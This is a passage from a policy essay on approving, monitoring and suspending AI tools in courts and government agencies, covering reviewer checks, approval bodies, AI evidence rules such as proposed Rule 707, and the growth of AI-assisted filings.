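**Access to the source file** has the best support. The debt collection assistant linked its findings to quotations that students could check in the original papers. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, while explanations that helped people verify the answer could reduce it. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor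 quality. Links are less useful for catching omissions, because a summary doesn't link to pages it leaves out.

The evidence on time pressure supports a minimum review time per case but doesn't establish how long it should be. An agency can use the fastest pace at which its reviewers still reached the required catch rate in the test with planted errors. Students using the debt collection assistant took a little over four minutes per case (own calculation), so a court that used it to cut review to two minutes would go beyond what the study tested. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audits to find officials who approve recommendations too fast to have checked them. These would catch the worst cases, though an official could evade them by leaving a file open without reviewing it.

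**Reviewers need authority to overrule the system without penalty.** The evidence for this is thin but worrying. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews with eight judges who used a bail risk assessment. Trainers told them that they kept full discretion, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. One judge took this as a stronger instruction to follow the recommendations than it was. An agency should therefore put the authority in writing and avoid targets for agreement with the system. It also needs to check a sample of overrides, because reviewers with this authority can still use it badly, as the overrides that kept defendants in jail suggest.

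Having reviewers make a first judgment before they see the system's answer is meant to keep them from getting stuck on that answer, which is what the Los Angeles judge feared. The direct evidence from legal work is weak. In one laboratory study cited by *Man and machine*, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Sticking to a first judgment protects against bad advice but also leads people to ignore good advice. Requiring a first judgment in every case would remove most of the time saved, so I would require it in a random 5% of cases and in any case where the decision could deprive someone of their liberty. The random cases would also show how often the system changes a reviewer's mind and whether the change is for the better.

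An agency could plant 50 errors every quarter and reduce each reviewer's caseload if the catch rate falls below the required level. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that accountability to other people reduces automation bias, so knowing about the checks may itself improve review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests monitoring how often each official overrides the system. This is cheaper and can identify an official who never disagrees with the system, but it can't show whether officials override the right cases.

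### When checking costs as much as the tool saves

Careful checking can use up all the time a tool saves, as in the 200-page asylum file example. Williams cites other work that calls this the "verification-value paradox". A lawyer who skips the checks saves a lot of time but risks missing errors.

The objection is right for some tasks and wrong for others, because confirming an answer is often quicker than finding it. In the debt collection study, the assistant cut review time by 30% to 34% on requirements that made students search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. It saved less time on tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, and that saving could have been due to chance. Training can steer people towards tasks that are easier to check. In Pakistan, judges with targeted training used the assistant more to improve and summarise text, and asked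 it fewer open-ended legal questions.

Agencies can also concentrate their checks where errors are frequent or severe. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 files are scanned and contain 1,400 of the 2,000 errors, and the agency has 10,000 hours for review. The catch rates here are invented.

| | Minutes per file | Catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time for every file | 6 | 40% | 1,200 |
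| Concentrated: scanned files | 20 | 75% | 350 |
| Concentrated: other files | 2.5 | 15% | 510 |

Concentrating the checks on scanned files cuts uncaught errors from 1,200 to 860 without extra hours. It is also reasonably fair to people with ordinary files, since about 0.6% of them are left with an uncaught error, compared with 1.75% of people with scanned files. If the errors in ordinary files were more serious, the agency would have to move some of the checking time back to those files.

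This only works if the agency knows which types of file the errors are in, which is another reason to measure error rates separately for each type. The agency should also thoroughly check a random sample of the ordinary files, because a model update could move the errors there.

Concentrating review on some files doesn't help when the worst errors are omissions that could be in any file and that reviewers can find only by redoing the work. In that case, the official or lawyer should do the work first, then run the tool to look for anything they missed. This saves no time, but it prevents the tool's omissions from misleading someone who hasn't read the file.

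## Who approves a system, and when approval lapses

After these tests of a system and its reviewers, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. Who decides matters because the people who know a tool best often have the strongest reasons to approve it.

### Five possible judges

| Body | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying agency | Its own files and staff, but often not the model's internals | Knows the work, may lack testers | Wants the savings and has usually spent money already | Can stop the project at any time |
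| Separate government office | Whatever a law or agreement gives it | Can build a team that tests many systems | No stake in the tool, but has political superiors | Only if a law or order grants it |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Often strong in testing, weaker in the agency's law | Wants to be hired again | None, though it can publish a bad report if the contract lets it |
| Professional regulator | Can question the firms it licenses | Knows professional duties, less about software | Protects the public, and sometimes the profession's income | Can refuse or withdraw a licence |
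| Court | Evidence from the parties, and orders to disclose more | Knows the law, relies on experts for the rest | Independent, unless it is judging its own tools | Can declare a use unlawful, usually after the harm |

An agency can reject its own system, as Amsterdam did when it shelved its welfare model after the live pilot went badly. But requiring agencies to review their own systems may achieve little. Some US agencies missed the federal deadline with their reviews unfinished.

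The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate office within the US Commerce Department, has expertise in testing frontier models, the most capable ones, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and all five major US developers had agreed to give it early access. But the agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not given the center permanent legal standing. The White House pushed out one director four days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. An office that approves government AI would need a statute that protects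 its access, its director and its right to publish.

Outside auditors can find what an agency misses, as journalists at Lighthouse Reports did when they examined Amsterdam's data. But the journalists had no power to stop the model, and they could do the work only because the city cooperated. When the auditor is a commercial firm, a vendor can also switch to a more lenient one.

Courts have the strongest powers but usually act last. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that South Wales Police had used facial recognition in breach of privacy and equality law. The judges held that the police had to check the software for bias even though the vendor kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing but warned them not to rely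 on it alone (Singh and Devi, 2026, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*). The court acknowledged that the algorithm's secrecy made the score harder for the defendant to challenge.

For a system that handles thousands of claims, it would probably be best to divide the work. The agency assembles the evidence and pays for an audit, a separate office chooses the auditor, and that office can say no. This would be excessive for a county's memo tool, where a signed decision by the county based on a shared test should do. A court's own tools need another arrangement, because an executive office that could veto judges' software would gain some influence over the judges. A committee of judges should decide, with outside testers. (A legislature might reserve the most consequential systems for its own approval.)

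### Licensing an AI lawyer

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law. Their bans on *unauthorised practice* work as a crude approval system for legal software, in which nobody has to test the software. A company that sells individual legal advice from software risks legal action even if the software is excellent, while a licensed lawyer may use the same software even if it is poor, but is responsible for the result.

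England and Wales reserve only some legal activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. A company needs no licence to sell legal advice outside these activities through a chatbot. The review for the Legal Services Board found that professional obligations attach to the regulated person or firm, not to the technology, so when no lawyer is involved there may be no identifiable person who owes them. Only 5 of the 234 documents it examined were assurance schemes, under which someone checks a product against a standard. In practice, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft partly substitute for regulation, but these companies can change the policies at any time and give harmed consumers no meaningful redress.

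A regulator can approve an AI legal service by licensing the firm that provides it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The SRA said it had examined how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, where the SRA considered the risk of fabrication high, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

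The ban on case law is sensible because it confines the tool to work that people can check against an invoice and a court form. But the SRA announced no error rate or threshold, and neither it nor the firm seems to have published one since. The conditions also mainly protect the client. Courts can miss defects in debt claims, as the Los Angeles audit showed, so a regulator of debt-recovery software should also count how often the software is used against people who do not owe the money.

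In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that lets approved businesses operate outside some of the usual rules while a regulator monitors them. Applicants include firms owned by non-lawyers and services that rely on software. The sandbox office assesses the risk of three harms to customers: getting a wrong legal result, losing a right through ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need. It sets reporting duties according to that risk and has published counts of services and complaints.

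Complaints have been rare, which is mildly reassuring about the sandbox as a whole. But the low number is weak evidence about AI, because many participants are ordinary firms with unusual owners, and customers who never learn that they lost a right won't complain. For example, if a tool gives 50,000 answers and 1,000 contain a wrong deadline, but only five customers notice and complain, the regulator sees one complaint per 10,000 answers while the error rate is 2%. A sandbox could cheaply find the errors that complaints miss by having lawyers review a random sample of answers every quarter and publishing the error rate for each tool.

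### AI output as evidence: proposed Rule 707

Courts also have to judge AI when a party offers its output as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. Judges also draw on factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Singh and Devi list these factors as testability, peer review, the known or potential error rate, standards for operating the technique, and acceptance among scientists.

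An expert who relies on AI already has to pass this test. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a police officer who runs a photograph through facial recognition and tells the jury that it matched the defendant, with no idea how the system works (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

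Proposed Rule 707 would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to such output. The committee published a first version in August 2025 and redrafted it in May 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Under the redraft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The other side would have to receive notice. Under the draft guidance, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

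Critics have attacked the proposal from several directions:

- *It covers too much.* AAJ (2026), the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, complained that the first draft's exemption for "simple scientific instruments" was unclear. It feared that the rule would catch routine evidence such as geolocation data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", but defines that as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A satnav's estimated time of arrival arguably qualifies.
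- *It would admit bad evidence.* Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, argued that the first version would encourage parties to introduce unreliable output. The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert goes some way to answering this.
- *It costs too much.* Experts are expensive, which favours rich litigants. However, the present rules also cost money, because a tenant who faces a landlord's AI-generated report may need an expert to attack it.
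- *It borrows the wrong test.* A witness in the January hearing, whose testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published, wanted standards written for machines instead of the vocabulary of human experts. Bellin prefers to use the law of hearsay, which restricts statements made outside court. The committee doubts that hearsay law applies, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.
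- *Nobody needs it yet.* Some commenters saw no current problem, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The proposal has no legal force and may never get any. In May, the committee declined to move it forward. On October 15, it heard from panels of experts, who struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On November 3, Overley (2026) reported in Law360 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. If the committee revives the redraft, it must first publish the new version for comment again.

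Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system, training methods and prompts used to produce their evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). In November the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule requiring human review of all filings, but it covers lawyers' papers rather than evidence, as Keckley (2026) reports in *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules*.

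Rule 707 would be a useful model for approval because it calls for validation on similar cases and access for independent evaluators. But it sets no maximum error rate and covers only evidence that parties offer, so a judge could exclude a company's AI damages estimate for lack of validation and still rely on an untested AI summary of a motion.

### Secret tests

In early August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but described it only in general terms. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking information about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret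 de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, the government told Protect Democracy that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government's grounds include national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) found no court ruling on these claims.

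The national security exemption covers classified information, but TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* earlier reported that the framework itself was unclassified and that only parts of the process, such as a benchmark for identifying frontier models, were secret. The seven-page document may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later, and a judge could settle the question by reading it.

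Many legal AI products run on these models. A court that buys such a product cannot tell whether the government reviewed the underlying model or what the reviewers looked for. If a vendor advertises such a review, the court should give it almost no weight as evidence of legal ability, because a model that poses little risk of cyberattacks can still miss controlling precedents.

There are good reasons to keep some things secret. Test questions lose their value once they leak, and parties could exploit a weakness that is disclosed before it is fixed. Companies may also share more with testers who keep their secrets. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that the makers of forensic tools are reluctant to reveal methods that took years and a lot of money to develop.

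But people who lose a benefit or their liberty need to know enough to challenge the system that contributed to the decision. Secrecy also lets officials favour friendly companies without anyone noticing. Protect Democracy raises this concern about the federal framework, although it has not shown that favouritism occurred.

Most of the conflict disappears once an agency separates the method from the test material. It should publish what it tested, how many cases it used, the thresholds, the results for each group and the kinds of error it found. It can withhold the questions, personal data, source code and any weakness the vendor has not yet fixed. Where someone's case depends on withheld material, a judge can let that person's expert examine it under a confidentiality order. A vendor that refuses even this should not sell to courts or benefits agencies. The judges in *Bridges* were right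 that a public body can't use a contract to avoid its duty to check.

### The approval file

An approval should be a document that sets out exactly what staff may do with a system and explains why to outsiders. The example below is for the invented disability tool tested earlier, which performed well on typed files and badly on scanned ones.

| Entry | Disability tool |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, its instructions and the software that reads the files, each with a version number |
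| Permitted tasks | Recommends approval or denial on adults' claims with typed files; an examiner decides |
| Results by task and group | Would deny 4 of 320 people who clearly qualify (1.3%); no outside evidence used in 3,800 typed claims; too few claims with foreign-language records to show that it meets the limit |
| Known failures | Would deny 12.5% of clearly qualified people with scanned files; once used another patient's blood test; missed 75 of 300 contested claims |
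| Responsible official | A named deputy director who can switch it off without asking anyone |
| Monitoring limits | Suspension at 9 wrongful denials in a monthly sample of 200 people who clearly qualify; weekly rerun of 500 stored claims |
| Fallback | Examiners decide from the full file, with enough staff to do so |

The file should also record the reviewers' catch rate and the workload at which the agency measured it, because the approval holds only for that workload.

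Agencies are likely to neglect the fallback for when a tool is switched off. Suppose 3,000 typed claims arrive each week, and an examiner needs 60 minutes for each with the tool and 90 without it. If the agency has cut its staff to 3,000 hours a week, examiners can decide only 2,000 claims a week without the tool, and the backlog grows by 1,000 a week. The deputy director will be very reluctant to switch it off. Before approval, the agency should show where the other 1,500 hours a week would come from, for example from trained staff in other offices, and practise working without the tool for a day or two.

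### What ends an approval

Approval should lapse automatically when the evidence behind it no longer applies to the system in use. Otherwise, someone has to argue for stopping a tool that people already depend on.

| Event | Immediate response | Before the tool resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Keep the tested version, or stop | Repeat the held-out test with fresh cases |
| Change in law | Stop using it on affected claims when the change takes effect | Have experts write new reference answers and test against them |
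| New population | Keep the new group's claims with examiners | Test a sufficiently large sample from that group |
| Breached error limit | Suspend the affected task | Find the cause, fix it, retest and reopen affected cases |
| Serious incident, such as a leak of medical files | Stop all uses until the extent is clear | Have someone outside the project investigate |

Vendors will object that they update models constantly, and that a full test each time would leave agencies with outdated and insecure software. That worry is reasonable for security patches. The agency could rerun its 500 stored claims on the patched version, allow its use for two weeks with extra checks, and complete the full test during that time. For ordinary updates, the contract should require the vendor to give notice and keep the approved version available until the agency has tested the new one. Without that commitment,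 the vendor could effectively end the approval at any time by withdrawing the approved version.

Some changes are too gradual to trigger any of the five events. Claimants' illnesses change, hospitals adopt new forms, and examiners pick up habits. An expiry date, perhaps after a year, forces the agency to review the system again. The body that granted the approval should also restore it, because the manager with the growing backlog will be tempted to accept the first plausible explanation.

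### A monitoring limit that triggers suspension

To approve the disability tool, the agency had to show that the tool would wrongly deny fewer than 6% of people who clearly qualify. Each month, experts who cannot see the tool's output review randomly chosen typed claims until they have found 200 people who clearly qualify, then count how many of them the tool would have denied. If the true rate of wrongful denial for typed claims is 2%, they can expect to count about 4.

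The agency suspends the tool if they find 9 or more. If the rate is still 2%, they will find that many by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 6%, the agency has an 85% chance of catching the increase in the first month and a 98% chance within two.

Nine out of 200 is only 4.5%, so the tool can be suspended before anyone has proved that it breached the 6% limit. This is deliberate, because if the agency waited until it was 95% confident that the rate was above 6%, it would need 19 wrongful denials in one sample, and more claimants would be wrongly denied in the meantime.

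In March the experts find 11. The deputy director switches off the tool that afternoon, and examiners go back to the full files. Staff discover that the vendor changed the file-reading software in late February, and that the tool now skips the second page of a common hospital form. The weekly rerun missed the problem because none of the 500 stored claims contained that form. The agency reopens every claim that examiners have denied on the tool's recommendation since the change, adds claims with the form to the stored set, and repeats the held-out test on the repaired version.

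If a third of claimants clearly qualify, this monitoring takes experts about 900 hours a month, because they must review about 600 claims at 90 minutes each. Even a tool whose rate of wrongful recommendations stays at 2% has about a 22% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year. But with 12,000 typed claims a month, about 4,000 come from people who clearly qualify, so a rise from 2% to 6% means 160 more wrongful recommendations every month. Smaller weekly samples could catch a sudden jump sooner, but the agency would have to set a new trigger to avoid more false alarms.

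## Coping with more filings, decisions and rules

An AI system can pass every test and still leave people with more legal work than they can handle. AI makes it quick to write a claim, pad a brief, issue a decision or draft a regulation, but judges, opponents and the public still need about as long as before to read these documents. A worker might generate a 40-page claim in ten minutes, and the employer's lawyer might then need three hours to answer it.

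### How fast filings are growing

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, at least one party represented themselves in roughly 11% of cases. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490 in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, rather than defendants.

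Each case also produces more entries on the court's record. In the first 180 days of a self-represented case, the number rose from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 in mid-2025. In cases with lawyers on both sides, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers probably use AI to write more too. Yet cases finished about as quickly as before. Federal judges and their staff seem to have kept up with the extra work so far, though the data don't show whether they worked longer or read less carefully.

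To look for AI use in the complaints, Shah and Levy randomly selected 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because the 2026 figure comes from 36 flagged complaints in a sample of 200, the share Pangram would flag among all complaints from that period could be anywhere from about 13% to 24% (own arithmetic).

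A flag shows that some of the text resembles AI writing, but not who used the AI or whether they would have sued without it. The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people without lawyers, and it comes from a public archive that under-represents people without lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark the study cites did not test Pangram on legal text. It adds that AI detectors tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers and to miss paraphrased AI text.

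Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers this objection by showing that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal prose for AI text. But this result doesn't show how much AI text Pangram misses, so the 18% is better evidence of a steep rise than of the actual level.

A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found a similar rise by another method. It scored 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers on three features of style, such as unusually even sentence lengths. The share with a high score was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before among complaints that people wrote freely, and 4.3 points higher among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

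### Did AI cause the rise?

Neither study proves that AI caused more people to sue. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, and both studies present their findings as a pattern whose cause they have not identified.

The pattern is fairly consistent with AI as a cause. Self-representation rose most in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and hardly at all in patent cases. It exceeded its earlier peak in all but six states, so a local policy is an unlikely explanation. The rise sped up as more people used ChatGPT, rather than jumping suddenly when it appeared, which matches how new technologies usually spread.

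Georgetown Law points to household debt and to the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. The debt explanation is weakened by the fact that people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly, though hardship could still stop a plaintiff from hiring a lawyer. The agencies' retreat may explain some of the growth in 2025, but the share of self-represented cases had already risen in 2024.

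The strongest official claim that AI is increasing caseloads comes from Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes. Its workload grew by more than 70% in three years, and its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the principal cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026) reports him saying that changes in the labour market do not explain the growth.

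The Commission dealt with about 30,000 matters a year until 2023 and projected up to 55,000 for 2025–26, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that about 40% of applicants in a survey conducted for the Commission, which covered 408 people, said they had used generative AI. If that share held for all 55,000 matters, 22,000 applicants used it. By this rough calculation, AI explains more than half of the 25,000 extra matters only if at least 57% of those users would not have applied without it.

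That is possible, and the required share falls if the survey missed some AI use. Commission members saw signs of AI in 50% to 75% of cases, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). The Commission's researchers describe how AI could create claims by directing people who can't claim unfair dismissal to another type of claim, removing the effort that used to put some of them off, and overstating their chances. AI probably caused part of the growth, but nobody knows how much, because many workers who would have applied anyway will also have used a chatbot.

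A growing backlog is poor evidence of AI's effect because it can have other causes, as British employment tribunals show. In April to June 2026, they received 28% more claims from individual workers than a year earlier but closed 6% fewer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Mondaq's *Employment Tribunal claims are rising rapidly* cites minutes of a tribunal user group from October 2025 in which AI is blamed for overly complex claims by people without lawyers. But hearings are also postponed because there are too few judges, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026).

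### A queue that grows by 150 a month

Suppose a court can close 1,000 cases a month. It keeps pace if it receives 950, but if it receives 1,150, its backlog grows by 150 a month, or 1,800 in a year. Someone who files at the end of that year waits nearly two months longer than before. If filings then drop back to 950, the court can cut the backlog by only 50 cases a month and needs three years to clear it.

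Longer filings can create a backlog even if the number of cases stays the same. A court that can close 1,000 cases a month can keep up with 950 new ones. If each case takes 10% more time, the court can close only about 909 a month, so it falls behind.

Next, the judges get an AI assistant and close 1,300 cases a month. With 1,150 new cases a month, the backlog of 1,800 disappears in a year. But if the losing side appeals in 10% of cases, the appeal court now receives 130 appeals a month instead of 100. If it can close only 105, it has a backlog of 300 by the end of the year, and people who appeal wait almost three months longer. The first court could accurately report that it had cleared its backlog, even though appeals now take longer. An agency or court that speeds up one stage should first estimate the extra work for the next one, and pay for it.

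This has already happened in the UK, though AI was not the cause. Appeals to the immigration tribunal rose steeply from late 2023 as the Home Office worked through its old asylum claims. In April to June 2026, the tribunal closed 30% more cases than a year earlier, but it still received more cases (22,000) than it closed (17,000). The average case took 65 weeks, 13 weeks longer than before, according to the Ministry of Justice.

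Delays at one institution can also create work for another. Self-represented filings in the federal court in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Nearly all of the growth came from petitions asking a judge to order the US immigration agency to act, which people usually file when an application has been pending too long.

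The employment tribunals have a queue like the imaginary court's. In that quarter they received 14,000 individual claims and closed 6,100, with 70,000 still open. At that pace, they would need almost three years to clear the open claims even if nobody filed another.

### When more claims mean more justice

Many of the extra claims may be valid ones that people could not previously afford to bring. Low-income Americans don't get enough help with most of their legal problems, so the number of past filings did not measure how many people had been wronged. In Michigan, for example, few people appealed MiDAS's fraud findings, although most of the findings were wrong.

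The results of federal cases give this view some support. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. If the new claims were mostly meritless, the share that settled should have fallen.

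Cohen-Sasson's result is less encouraging for complaints that look AI-written. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of other freely written complaints, and there was no sign that they won more often. The two findings are compatible because the first compares all self-represented cases over time, while Cohen-Sasson compares two groups of recent cases. AI seems to help people get into court more than it helps them win, though many recent cases are still open and may end differently.

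British benefit appeals give a stronger reason not to treat a rise in filings as abuse. New appeals rose 55% in a year, to 46,000 in the quarter. Of the appeals that reached a hearing, 60% succeeded, the same as a year earlier. The average case took 37 weeks, so it is too early to say whether the newest appeals are as strong. But if even a third of them are, turning the new appeals away would leave thousands of people without money they are owed.

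Delay is itself a harm. UK employment hearings often take place up to three years after the events, according to DAC Beachcroft. By then, witnesses have forgotten details and a worker may have run out of savings. Employers are affected too. One Australian employer told the Commission's researchers that contested dismissals had risen almost tenfold since early 2024. Weak claims harm both honest claimants and wrongly accused employers by delaying their hearings.

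### Rules that agencies write faster than people can read

In rulemaking, the increase in volume can come from the government. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and explain the final version, and they must follow the same steps to repeal a rule. The Department of Transportation and the Treasury already use AI for some of this work. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation.

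A consumer group with three analysts who each need two weeks to study a proposal can answer 12 proposals in an eight-week comment period. If an agency publishes 40 at once, the group has to ignore 28, and any mistakes in those may go unnoticed. An agency that uses AI to draft more rules should lengthen the comment period when it has many proposals open, or publish them in stages.

The public can also flood agencies with comments. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. Language models make such campaigns harder to spot, because they can word every comment differently.

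Agencies should judge comments by their content, so a thousand versions of one argument should count for no more than one good version. Staff may miss the single comment with an important new fact, such as an engineer's warning that a part fails in cold weather. Using AI to group similar comments makes sense, but the agency should test it for omissions. Testers could plant 100 comments, each with a different factual objection, among 50,000 near-duplicates. If only 85 of the objections appear in the AI's summary, the agency can expect to overlook about 15% of similar ones. Staff should therefore read every comment that fits no group, and a random sample from each group.

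An agency must also give its own reasons. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have judged an agency's action on the reasons it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. A language model weakens this safeguard because it can write a plausible justification for almost any repeal after officials have chosen the result. The published reasons could look thorough even if no official had weighed the evidence.

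AI can still help with the drafting, as staff and contractors always have. But before anyone asks the AI for a draft, a named official should write down the problem, the main evidence and the alternatives they rejected. The agency should keep this note, along with the instructions it gave the AI. Someone outside the drafting team can then compare the note with the published reasons. If the final rule rests on a study that the official had never heard of, the official needs to read the study and reconsider the decision before signing.

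### What each remedy prevents, and who pays for it

| Remedy | What it prevents | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Speculative claims, but also good claims for small sums | People with little money |
| Filing limits | Repeated baseless claims and padded documents | People with several real disputes or a complicated one |
| Identity checks | Comments and claims in false names | People without documents, or who fear retaliation |
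| AI triage | Urgent cases waiting behind routine ones | People whose case the system misreads |
| Simpler procedures | Long documents in simple disputes | Courts that must redesign their process, and people with unusual cases |
| More adjudicators | A growing backlog | Taxpayers |
| Minimum response periods | Decisions before people can answer | Whoever needs a quick result |
| Delay before irreversible effects | Losses that a later appeal can't undo | Whoever would benefit from the decision |

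Fees quickly reduce the number of claims but are poor at separating good claims from bad ones. The UK introduced employment tribunal fees in 2013, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded did not rise, and the Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. In the immigration tribunal, which still charges a fee, 17% of the cases closed in April to June 2026 ended because the appellant had not paid, up from 9% a year earlier. That figure does not measure how many of those appellants had a good case.

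Limits on repeat claimants are fairer, but they would probably miss most of the growth in filings. Rose (2026) reports in *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* that an Australian bill introduced in June 2026 would let the Fair Work Commission decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims. But in Cohen-Sasson's US sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before. Page limits would do more to reduce the length of filings, provided people can ask for an exception.

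Identity checks suit public comments better than lawsuits, where the other side usually knows who is suing. An agency could send a confirmation message to each commenter's address and check a sample more closely. The agency should still read anonymous comments for facts it can verify, because a worker who reports a safety problem may have good reason to hide their name.

From October 20, 2026, the Fair Work Commission also requires people to disclose their use of AI and check its output themselves. This may reduce false citations, but Hall & Wilcox point out that the requirement applies only after someone has decided to file, while AI has the most influence before then. Better information before filing could help both sides. For example, workers could learn from a short official questionnaire that they missed the deadline, or that they have a good claim of a different type.

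AI can help courts sort the claims that arrive, but it shouldn't reject any. If it puts 300 of the imaginary court's 1,150 monthly cases on a slow track and misjudges 5% of them, 15 urgent cases a month will wait. Staff should review a random sample of the slow track every week, and people should have a simple way to say that their case is urgent.

Simpler procedures look more promising. In a pilot at the Fair Work Commission, staff contact both sides within about 14 days, often before the employer has written a response, and try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest many cases can end quickly this way, according to the Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). The Commission chose suitable cases for the pilot, so the results may be worse for other cases. Staff need to make sure tired claimants don't give up good claims.

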